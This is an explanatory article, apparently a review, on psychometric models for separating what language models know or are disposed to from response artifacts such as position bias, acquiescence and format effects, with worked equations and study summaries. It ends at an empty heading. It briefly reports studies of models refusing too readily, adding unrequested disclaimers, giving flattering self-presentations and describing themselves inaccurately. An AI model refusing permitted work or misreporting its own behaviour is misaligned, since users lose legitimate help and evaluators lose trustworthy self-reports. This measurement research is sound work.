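# Psychometric models for separating dispositions from response artifacts in language model evaluations

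## Why one score can hide different dispositions

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that uses people's test answers to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as ability, attitude or temperament. An answer usually has more than one cause. Someone who ticks "agree" may hold the opinion or may tend to agree with most statements, and psychologists have built statistical models to separate these causes. Researchers now apply these statistical models to test answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this young field.

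Two models can get the same score on a four-option test for different reasons. Suppose model X can solve 60% of the questions and guesses evenly among A, B, C and D on the rest, so it scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%. Model Y can solve only 50% and picks A on the rest. If A is the correct answer to 40% of the questions, Y also scores 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 70%. Y's score would rise to 80% if A were correct 60% of the time and fall to 62.5% if each letter were correct equally often, while X's would stay at 70% in both cases.

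Splitting accuracy by the position of the correct answer separates the two models at once.

| | Overall | A is correct | Another letter is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model Y | 70% | 100% | 50% |

The split also yields numbers for what each model knows and how it guesses. Write K for the share of questions a model knows and g for the probability that a guess lands on A. Assume that the guesses which miss A fall evenly on B, C and D. Then:

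accuracy when A is correct = K + (1 − K) × g

accuracy when another letter is correct = K + (1 − K) × (1 − g)/3

Adding three times the second equation to the first cancels g and gives K = (first accuracy + 3 × second accuracy − 1)/3. For Y, K = (1.00 + 1.50 − 1)/3 = 0.50, and the first equation then gives g = 1. For X, the same steps give K = 0.60 and g = 0.25. An evaluator who doubts the assumption about B, C and D can compute a separate accuracy for each of the four letters. The equations also assume that the model knows the same share of questions whichever letter is correct, which could fail if the questions with answer A were easier than the others.

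Moving the correct answer around within the same questions removes that worry. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, by placing every correct answer at A, then at B, and so on. With five sample questions in the prompt and no reasoning before the answer, the small model Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 56.9 percentage points between its best and worst position. The gap was 2.2 points for GPT-5.2 and almost zero for models that write out long reasoning first.

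A small gap does not prove that a model has no habit. Under the two equations, the gap between A and the other letters equals (1 − K) × (4g − 1)/3, so it shrinks when the model guesses more evenly and also when it knows more of the answers. A model that knows 90% of the answers and picks A on all the others shows a gap of only 10 points. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on a Chinese version of the questions.

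### Dispositions and response artifacts

A *disposition* is a stable tendency or ability that evaluators want to measure, which in this example is the share of questions a model knows. A *response artifact* is a part of the answer pattern that comes from the format or a general answering habit rather than the content of the question, such as Y's tendency to choose A. The 70% is a *raw score*, a proportion computed directly from the answers. Refusal rates, agreement rates and win rates are also raw scores. The two equations form a *measurement model*, which links unobserved parameters (here K and g) to the probabilities of the observed answers.

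Artifacts repeat across questions, so asking more questions of the same kind will not average them out as it would random noise. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, point out that a habit of answering towards one end of a scale can make a respondent look consistent, and so make a questionnaire look reliable, even when the trait it is meant to measure has little effect on the answers.

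Y's habit is an example of *position bias*, a preference for an option because of its place in the list. But A is both a letter and a position, so the preference could be for either. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided D when researchers moved the correct answer through all four positions. The researchers could not tell whether the models were avoiding the letter or the last position, because D was always the last option.

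*Acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is easy to confuse with a preference for a particular answer word. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) took questions about legal texts that offered a neutral choice, such as "valid" or "void", and reworded them as yes/no questions about the first option. In English, answers equivalent to the second option rose by 31% to 203% across five models. Braun concluded that the models favour "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement, but his counts for "Do you disagree that ...?" don't fit this conclusion well. In that wording, "no" stands for the first option, yet all five models answered "no" less often than they had picked the first option in the neutral version (1,390 times against 2,915 for Llama-3.1-8B). A reluctance to endorse whatever the question proposes would fit those counts better.

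Later evidence for a preference for the word itself is stronger. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight recent models about moral vignettes in six languages, wording each question in two opposite ways ("wrong?" and "right?"). On plain yes/no questions, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no". On average, models gave a judgment 22 percentage points less often when the question named that judgment than when it named the opposite. When the same models answered with a letter that stood for a full statement, they leaned slightly towards the term in the question. The lean towards "no" therefore seems specific to the yes/no format rather than part of a general tendency to reject.

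*Refusal habits* can differ greatly between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent identical biology prompts to 19 models and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Whether a refusal counts as an artifact depends on the purpose of the test. Refusals hide what a model knows in a test of biological knowledge, but they are part of the behaviour being measured in a test of caution. Even then, a model that refuses everything has not shown that it can recognise a dangerous request.

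The remaining group, *format effects*, covers changes in presentation that leave the question intact. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the sample questions in a prompt, and MMLU accuracy moved by 18 to 29 points in three small open models. They could rank any of the three first by choosing the character. Some format effects may arise in the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) attributes much of the difference in accuracy between prompt formats to whether a program could extract an answer from the reply. A broader check, central to *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), is to pose one question as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended.

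### Four kinds of measurement model

Psychologists met the same difficulty with the Implicit Association Test, which infers racial bias from how quickly people sort faces and words. Older people get higher bias scores than younger people, which could reflect stronger racial associations or a weaker ability to suppress them. *A Tutorial on Response-Time Extended Multinomial Processing Tree Models in Social Cognition* (Wilson, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fitted a model with separate parameters for the two and found that the older group was weaker at suppression, while the associations did not differ between the age groups.

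That model was a *processing tree*, in which an answer results from a sequence of unobserved steps, each taken with some probability. The equations for X and Y form a very small processing tree, in which the language model either has learned the answer or guesses. Processing trees require counts of each type of answer under several conditions. Schmidt, Erdfelder and Heck (2022) stress in *Tutorial on Multinomial Processing Tree Modeling* that the tree has to suit the particular experiment.

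*Signal detection* theory applies when a respondent must tell two kinds of case apart, such as harmful and harmless requests. Each case produces some amount of evidence, and the respondent gives a particular response when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity* (d′) measures how well the respondent tells the two kinds apart, and the *criterion* (c) measures how much evidence the respondent needs before giving that response. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains for human vision, separating the two quantities requires both the rate of correct detections and the rate of false alarms, so the data must include both kinds of case.

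An *item response model* calculates the probability of an answer from a trait of the respondent and properties of the question. It needs data from many respondents answering many of the same questions. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 189 language models and 31,554 questions.

In a *diffusion model*, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries. The boundary it reaches determines the choice, and the time it takes to get there is the decision time. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* lists three main parameters: the average speed of accumulation, the distance between the boundaries (a wider gap means slower, more careful answers) and the time spent on everything other than deciding. Fitting them requires both the choice and the response time on many trials.

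### Log-odds and the two-parameter logistic model

Many of these models use log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 correspond to log-odds of −2.20, 0, 1.10 and 2.20. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can add and subtract influences on this scale without predicting a probability below 0 or above 1.

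The most common item response model, the two-parameter logistic, gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

which is the same as saying that the log-odds equal a(θ − b). Here θ (theta) is the respondent's ability and b is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale as ability: a respondent with θ = b has a 50% chance. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the question separates respondents just above that point from those just below it.

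On a question with b = 0.5 and a = 2, a respondent with θ = 1 has log-odds of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, which is a 0.73 probability of answering correctly. A respondent with θ = 0 has log-odds of −1 and a probability of 0.27. If the question had a = 0.5, the same two respondents would have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44, so a right answer would be much weaker evidence about the respondent's θ.

This formula gives a very weak respondent almost no chance of answering correctly, but a blind guesser on a four-option test gets about a quarter of the questions right. The formula also doesn't account for a preference for A. If many of the models in the grid shared Y's habit of choosing A, the questions with answer A would appear easy. Fei and colleagues therefore give each language model its own position preferences alongside its ability.

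### Identifiability and selective influence

Parameters are *identifiable* when no two sets of values predict the same data. Overall accuracy alone does not identify K and g in the opening example, because any K from 0.50 to 0.625, paired with the right g, produces exactly 70% on that test. Splitting accuracy by position supplies the missing equation. Even then, g cannot be estimated for a model that knows every answer, because it never guesses. The two-parameter logistic has a milder version of the problem. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so analysts fix the scale by convention, usually by setting the average ability to zero. Wilson and colleagues recommend simulating answers from known parameter values and checking whether the fitted model recovers them.

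A parameter with a unique estimate may still not measure the process it is named after. K, for example, may not measure knowledge. Researchers can check this by testing for *selective influence*, which means that a manipulation aimed at one process changes that process's parameter and no others. Harder questions should lower K without changing g. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) apply this idea to people judging whether statements are true. They varied the proportion of true statements in the test, which should change how people guess but not what they know.

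*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* says that strictly selective effects, in which a manipulation changes only the parameter it is meant to change, are rare in practice. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* lists studies in which telling people to hurry changed the speed at which evidence accumulated as well as the distance between the boundaries. A parameter that responds mostly to the manipulation meant to change it may still be useful, but its name slightly overstates how specific it is.

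### When the respondent is a language model

Unlike a person, a language model that starts each time from an empty conversation does not remember its earlier answers, so an evaluator can ask it the same question in every option order and in opposite wordings. Meyer and colleagues presented each questionnaire item in a fresh context for this reason. However, if the software always selects the most probable next word, repeating a question word for word should produce the same answer and add no information. The test may also have been in the model's training data, which could affect its answers even in an empty conversation.

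Language models generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and evaluators can sometimes read these probabilities directly. Where a person answers only "B", a model may assign 55% to B, 30% to A and so on. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) used these probabilities to correct models' preference for particular answer words. It averaged the log-probability of each answer over a small balanced set of questions, then subtracted that average from the answer's log-probability on later questions. Corrections computed for one model, dataset or prompt format seldom worked as well on another, so the preference was not a fixed property of a model.

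Evaluators often have only partial access to token probabilities. Some commercial services reveal only the 20 most probable tokens, so Fei and colleagues had to assign zero probability to any answer option outside that list. The first token can also be a poor guide to the full reply. Huang and colleagues found that a fixed reading of the opening "yes" or "no" contradicted the full sentence in 31% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", compared with 3% for plain questions.

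The analogy between language models and people is weakest for response time. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides human reaction time into the time taken to perceive the stimulus, decide and move. The delay before a chatbot's answer depends on the hardware, how busy the server is and how much text the model writes, and no part of it obviously corresponds to decision time. Fitting a diffusion model to a language model therefore requires a substitute for decision time, and the usual candidate is the length of the model's written reasoning.

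## Agreement bias in personality questionnaires

Respondents to a personality questionnaire rate their agreement with a list of statements, for example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To separate acquiescence from the trait they want to measure, psychologists include *reverse-keyed* items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees regardless of content agrees with both.

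Meyer and colleagues used this contrast to find out what causes the personality differences that researchers have reported between language models. They gave 56 models the same questionnaires that large samples of people had completed, and concluded that the differences between models came mostly from response bias.

### Estimating trait and bias

Their measurement model is

answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + noise

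Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level and b is the response bias. The sign k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items. A high θ raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed items, whereas a positive b raises both. A respondent who tends to disagree has a negative b.

The algebra is easier on a centred scale, where the five answers count as −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 and the midpoint is zero. Write t for the centred trait, θ − m. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves

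forward mean: F = t + b

reverse mean: R = −t + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives F − R = 2t, and adding them gives F + R = 2b. So half the difference estimates the trait and half the sum estimates the bias:

t = (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2

Suppose a model averages +1.2 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and +0.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is (1.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.4 and its bias estimate is (1.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. The model scores a little above the midpoint on neuroticism and has a strong tendency to agree.

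Earlier papers have used versions of the half-sum. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, uses a rescaled version as its agreement index. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports an "agree bias" equal to F + R, or 2b. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 (b = 0.3) and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (b = 0.75). The average for about a million people who had taken the same test online was close to zero.

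Ordinary scoring flips the answers to reverse-keyed items and then averages all the answers. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is t + (1 − 2p) × b, so the bias cancels only when p is one half. The table applies this formula to the model from the example and to a second model with a higher trait level and no bias.

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Score with trait 0.4, bias 0.8 | Score with trait 1.2, bias 0 |
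| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 100% | −0.4 | 1.2 |

Researchers cannot distinguish these two models using a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items. The first model also looks anxious or calm depending on which items the researcher picks.

### Results for the 56 models

The main questionnaire was the IPIP-NEO-300, which has 300 statements covering the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Between 40% and 60% of the statements for each trait are reverse-keyed. Responses from 20,993 people served as the human comparison. A second battery contained 24 scales and tasks on risk taking, with responses from 1,507 people. The models tested were 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

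The means F and R correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in their traits, because those with a high F have a low R, and positively if respondents differ mainly in agreement bias. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models.

Under the measurement model, the correlation ρ also gives the share of systematic variance that comes from bias, (1 + ρ)/2. That share was 81–90% for the language models and 9–16% for people.

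These percentages describe how respondents differ on items keyed in the same direction, not on the final score of a balanced questionnaire. For neuroticism, the models' correlation of +0.68 implies a bias share of 84%. But 27 of the 60 neuroticism items are reverse-keyed, so only a tenth of the bias (1 − 2 × 0.45) remains in the final score. The bias therefore contributes about 5% of the systematic variance in that score. If all the items were forward-keyed, it would contribute 84%.

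Balanced scoring removes the agreement bias, but the models' corrected estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, so their profiles were fairly flat and similar to each other.

Agreement bias also affects internal consistency, which psychologists measure by how strongly the answers to different items correlate after reverse-scoring. The bias raises the correlation between items keyed in the same direction and lowers it between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. In a balanced questionnaire these effects roughly cancel, so the items correlate on average only if they share a trait. Across all 29 instruments, the models' average correlation between items fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). It was close to zero on balanced instruments and averaged 0.61 on those with few or no reverse-keyed items, where Cronbach's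 alpha, the usual reliability coefficient, reached 0.85 to 0.96. Most researchers would take values that high as evidence of a coherent trait.

Meyer and colleagues also drew two profiles for each model, one from forward-keyed items and one from reverse-keyed items. The gap between the profiles reflects agreement bias, which had a mean absolute size of 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person. The human figure understates individual bias, because people who tend to agree and people who tend to disagree cancel out in the average. Comparing the models with individual people is fairer. In that comparison, the proprietary models matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but had roughly twice the bias on openness and extraversion. Model size made little difference among the open-weight models.

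Some models in the study leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so "agreement bias" is not quite the right name for the result. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split on yes/no questions, with some models strongly inclined to answer "yes" and others "no". This counts against the simple explanation that training models to please users makes them agree with everything.

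### When the assumptions fail

The measurement model assumes that trait and bias are independent across respondents. The two estimators for a single model do not depend on this assumption, but the formula for the variance share does. Violating the assumption seems to cause little error. If trait and bias correlated at 0.5, a true share of 80% would be estimated as 83%.

The limits of the answer scale can also hide a model's traits. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a trait estimate of zero, whatever it would have answered without the bias. Five of the 56 models each gave the same answer to all 300 items. Excluding them, the bias share is still 78–87%.

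A second assumption is that the bias is equally strong on forward and reverse items. Suppose a model with a trait of zero has a bias of 0.8 on forward items and none on reverse items. The estimators then give it a trait of 0.4 and a bias of 0.4. The average scores on the two item types cannot determine three unknowns (the trait and a separate bias for each type), so the error cannot be detected from the questionnaire alone.

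Conversely, misreading reverse-keyed items makes trait look like bias. Suppose a model has a trait of +1 and no bias, so it averages +1 on the forward items. If it understands half of the reverse-keyed items and treats the other half as forward-keyed, its reverse mean is 0 instead of −1. The estimators then give it a trait of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5. If it misreads all of the reverse-keyed items, they give it a trait of 0 and a bias of 1.

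Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation, which language models sometimes mishandle. Meyer and colleagues therefore recomputed the correlations using only reverse-keyed items without negation, and the values moved by between −0.03 and +0.08. This check does not cover statements like "I keep my cool", which contain no negation but which a model could still misunderstand. However, misreading alone could make the correlation positive only if models typically took more than half of the reverse-keyed items to mean their opposite. That seems unlikely for capable models, though less so for those with one or two billion parameters.

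Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested fourteen "decision models", newer systems that return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of text. After reverse-scoring, all fourteen models' answers were further from human answers on reverse-keyed items than on forward-keyed ones. Either misreading or response bias could produce that gap.

Balanced items also don't correct for *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A respondent who wants to appear calm rejects "I worry about things" and endorses "I keep my cool", just as a calm one would, so the half-difference counts this tendency as part of the trait. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received instructions to make a good impression. On ordinary rating scales, both models' scores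 rose for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness and fell for neuroticism. The shift was much smaller when the models had to choose between two statements that were about equally flattering.

### Human factor structures in model answers

The Big Five personality traits come from *factor analysis*, a method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. In people, questions about talking, socialising and taking the lead form one group, which psychologists call extraversion. If a questionnaire measures the same traits in language models, its questions should form the same groups when models answer them.

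Early studies found that language models' answers to personality questionnaires did not have the structure expected from human answers. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two questionnaires to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. The HEXACO-60 measures six personality dimensions, and the other questionnaire covered "dark" traits such as sadism. On the HEXACO-60, the human answers formed largely sensible groups. Fitting the expected structure gave impossible estimates for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. When the researchers derived the groups from the data instead, the first group in both GPT models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from different dimensions. A response bias would produce this pattern, because reverse-scoring turns a shared tendency to agree into low scores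 on all these items.

Average scores would have hidden the agreement bias. GPT-4's honesty scores correlated negatively with its dark-trait scores, as they do in people, so a researcher who looked only at those correlations might have concluded that the questionnaires were valid.

However, the design assumes that repeated samples from one model can stand in for a population of people. Factors found in human data describe how people differ, and there is no obvious reason why random variation within one model should follow the same pattern. Often the samples hardly vary at all. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, so Peereboom and colleagues had to leave the model out of the factor analysis. *Position* (2025) had to drop 18 of 60 items from a similar analysis of 100 GPT-4 runs for the same reason.

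Other researchers created variation by asking a model to answer as many different people. Sühr and colleagues used 100 short character descriptions and the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. None of the three language models they tested reproduced the five trait groups, although GPT-4 partly separated forward from reverse items. The factor model of the BFI-2 fits human answers acceptably when it includes a factor for acquiescence, but the software never reached a solution when this model was applied to the language models' answers. The reliability coefficients still looked respectable. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) also failed to recover the Big Five from OpenAI models that answered in character.

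More recent models do better at this. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models simulated many different people. In all four, the Big Five items grouped by trait, including reverse-scored items such as "is reserved".

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė got a more mixed result when 47 text-generating models answered workplace questionnaires as 100 real Lithuanian employees. They compared the factors in the simulated answers with those in the full human sample using Tucker's φ, which equals 1 for identical patterns and usually must reach 0.85 to count as fair similarity. The median model scored 0.82, the best overall model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.87, and the employees' own answers scored 0.97. The items also correlated too strongly in the simulated answers, averaging 0.36 for the median model compared with 0.22 in the human sample.

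Human factor structures broke down in earlier tests of language models, but they now hold for some models and methods. Success at simulating many people shows that a model has learned how traits go together in humans, but the model may not have those traits when it answers as itself.

### The case for stable signatures

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim that models have distinctive profiles, in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, 157 items in total, five times each in Chinese and English. Repeated runs of one model resembled each other much more than runs of different models did. A classifier trained on four runs identified which model had produced the fifth from its item answers with 81–83% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Classifiers trained on one language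 were up to 78% accurate in the other.

These results show that the answers are repeatable, but a response bias is repeatable too. A model that answered 4 to every item would have a stable profile and be easy to recognise. Shao and colleagues reverse-scored items where the original questionnaires required it, which removes the bias only from scales with equal numbers of forward and reverse items. Reverse-scoring makes no difference to the classifier, because flipping an answer keeps all the information about the bias. They also tried a second wording of the instructions, but with the same answer options. They did not compare forward with reverse items or reverse the answer scale.

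One part of their evidence does not fit a simple agreement bias. Most models scored high on fairness and agreeableness and low on dominance and sadism, while a uniform tendency to agree would raise the raw answers on all of these scales. Social desirability explains this shared pattern better, but a signature depends on how the models differ. Kimi-K2, for example, stood out for high scores on dominance and opposition to equality. The raw answers are public, so other researchers could calculate the half-sum and half-difference for each model and see how many of these differences remain after separating out agreement bias.

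Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, make a better-controlled case. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how pleasant or how concrete each word is, and collected about 75 million ratings. Their statistical model splits each rating into four parts besides the overall average:

- how models in general rate the word
- how high or low this model rates words in general
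- how this model departs from the others on this particular word
- random variation between repetitions

The second part captures a directional response bias, so the third part is free of it. The third part accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with gender. A model's departures on one property were easier to predict from its own departures on the other 13 than from those of other models.

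This is good evidence that models differ in more than a general lean towards high or low numbers, but it doesn't rule out every answering habit. A model that prefers the ends of the scale will give higher ratings to words that usually rate high and lower ratings to words that usually rate low, and this appears in the analysis as a departure on particular words. Rating words is also quite different from describing oneself, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict anything a model does elsewhere.

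Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested that link for self-descriptions. He wrote 300 items about behaviour that varies between language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and reverse-keyed about half of the rating items. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. The answers formed five factors distinct from the Big Five. These factors reappeared when he split the data or left out any one developer's models, although the match for verbosity was weaker without OpenAI's models. Alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor.

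That is much higher than Meyer and colleagues' work would suggest for a balanced questionnaire, but the final scales may not be balanced. Contreras kept the 100 items that fitted the factors best and set each item's direction by its statistical relation to the factor. If a response bias made answers to a forward and a reverse item rise together, this procedure would score both items in the same direction and keep the bias in the score.

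The self-descriptions also predicted behaviour poorly. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. The correlation between a model's self-description and the ratings of its replies averaged 0.09 across the five factors. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, with a wide margin of error. For guardedness, the trait that raters judged most reliably, it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters placed it nearly two standard deviations above the average.

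## Position bias in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice test has no reverse-keyed items, but an evaluator can get a similar contrast by reordering the options. A model that chooses an option for its content should choose it again in its new position, while a model that prefers A should still answer A.

### How large the bias is now

In their MMLU experiment, Li and colleagues moved every correct answer through all four positions and also varied the prompt. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for five of their eight models.

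| Model | No examples | Five examples | No examples, reasoning first | Five examples, reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Reasoning before answering reduced the gap for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the table, but GPT-5.2 had its largest gap when the prompt combined reasoning with examples. Larger size reduced the gap less consistently. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-32B. Results in English don't carry over to other languages. With reasoning and no examples, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic, while DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages tested. Position bias also affects models that judge pairs of answers or choose between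 gambles. For gambles, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning strengthened or reversed the bias in four small models.

The examples in a prompt can create a position preference by themselves. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 questions out of random words and picked the "correct" answers at random, so that no model could use the content to score better than 25%. When the correct answer was in the same position in the examples and in the test question, some models scored above 95%. A few of them mentioned the examples in their reasoning.

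The strongest reasoning models show almost no effect of order on some tests. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 law school admission questions, and the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed by only 0.1 points. But a random shuffle is a weak test of position bias. If each letter is correct about equally often before and after the shuffle, model Y from the opening example, which picks A whenever it doesn't know, will keep roughly the same score. Ku also checked how often the models chose each letter, which is more informative, and their choices did not differ significantly from an even spread. Near-perfect accuracy can still hide a habit like model Y's, because the models rarely meet a question they can't answer.

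*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models only the four answer options from 400 Ukrainian legal exam questions. Hiding the question gives position bias more influence over the model's choice. The correct answer appeared in each position in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first option 8% of the time.

This design also allows a test without a statistical model. If a language model ignored the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct answer in a given position would equal the rate at which it picks that position, so the four accuracies would add up to 1. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 0.12 with the correct answer first to 0.65 with it last, and the four values added up to 1.43. It therefore prefers the last position but can recognise some correct answers from the options alone. GPT-5.6 picked the four positions almost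 equally often, and its accuracies added up to 2.01.

An evaluator who presents each question's options in only one order cannot run this test. If the model favors the last option, the cause could be its position or its content. Fei and colleagues still try to separate the two with one order per question, by comparing many language models.

### The nominal response model

Their starting point is the *nominal response model*, which the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published in 1972. The two-parameter logistic model predicts only whether an answer is correct, whereas Bock's model predicts which option a respondent chooses. It gives each option k a *utility*, a number for how attractive the option is to a respondent with ability θ:

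utility of option k = a_k × θ + c_k

P(k) = exp(utility of k) / sum of exp(utility) over all the options

The intercept c is the option's attractiveness to a respondent with θ = 0, and the discrimination a determines how that attractiveness changes with ability. The table shows a worked example for an invented question whose correct answer is B.

| Option | a | c | Utility at θ = 1 | Probability at θ = 1 | Utility at θ = −1 | Probability at θ = −1 |
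| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 14% |
| B (correct) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 55% | −2 | 2% |
| C | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 12% | 0.5 | 23% |
| D | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 12% | 1.5 | 62% |

When the stronger respondent makes a mistake, it most often chooses A, while the weaker one mostly chooses D. A wrong answer of A is therefore evidence of higher ability than a wrong answer of D, but right-or-wrong scoring discards that evidence. Fei and colleagues calculate that recording which option was chosen, not just whether it was correct, doubles the average information a question gives about ability. When they estimated abilities only from the questions each language model got wrong, the ranking still correlated at 0.94 with the ranking based on all responses.

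In Bock's model, respondents differ only in θ. Two language models with θ = 1 must have the same probability of choosing each option on every question, so Bock's model can't represent one respondent's preference for option A. The intercepts can't represent it either, because each question's intercepts are the same for all respondents.

### Adding sharpness and position preference

Fei and colleagues add two terms for each language model j:

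u_jk = s_j × (a_k × θ_j + c_k + δ_jk)

The *position preference* δ (delta) raises or lowers the utility of the option in position k. The *sharpness* s, which physicists and machine-learning researchers call an inverse temperature, multiplies all the utilities. A value above 1 concentrates probability on the most attractive option, and a value below 1 spreads it more evenly, without changing the order of the options. Including s is meant to keep a confident style of answering from being mistaken for ability.

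Suppose a language model with θ = 1 has a preference of +1.5 for the first position and −0.5 for each of the others. With s = 1, the utilities of the invented question change from 0, 1, −0.5 and −0.5 to 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. The probability of A is then

exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(0.5) + exp(−1) + exp(−1)) = 4.48 / 6.87 = 65%

| Sharpness | Position preference | A | B (correct) | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
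| 1 | none | 20% | 55% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | towards A | 65% | 24% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | none | 11% | 81% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | towards A | 87% | 12% | 1% | 1% |

The preference changes the most likely answer from B to A, and higher sharpness makes this wrong answer even more likely. If the first two options swapped places, the same model (with s = 1) would choose the correct answer with a probability of 90%. An analyst who used Bock's model and knew only the probability of a correct answer would estimate the language model's ability as 0.3 from the original order and 2.1 from the swapped one.

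The full model, which the paper calls LLM-NRM, also allows for guessing on questions that are too hard:

P_j(k) = exp[(1 − G) × u_jk + G × ρ_jk] / the same expression summed over all the options

G = 1 / (1 + exp(−w + κ × (θ_j − b)))

The weight G lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the question's difficulty b exceeds the language model's ability. The choice depends on u when G is near 0 and on ρ (rho) when G is near 1. The ρ values describe which positions the language model favours when it guesses. The constants w and κ (kappa) are the same for all language models and questions, and b comes from the question's a and c values.

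### What the data and constraints can fix

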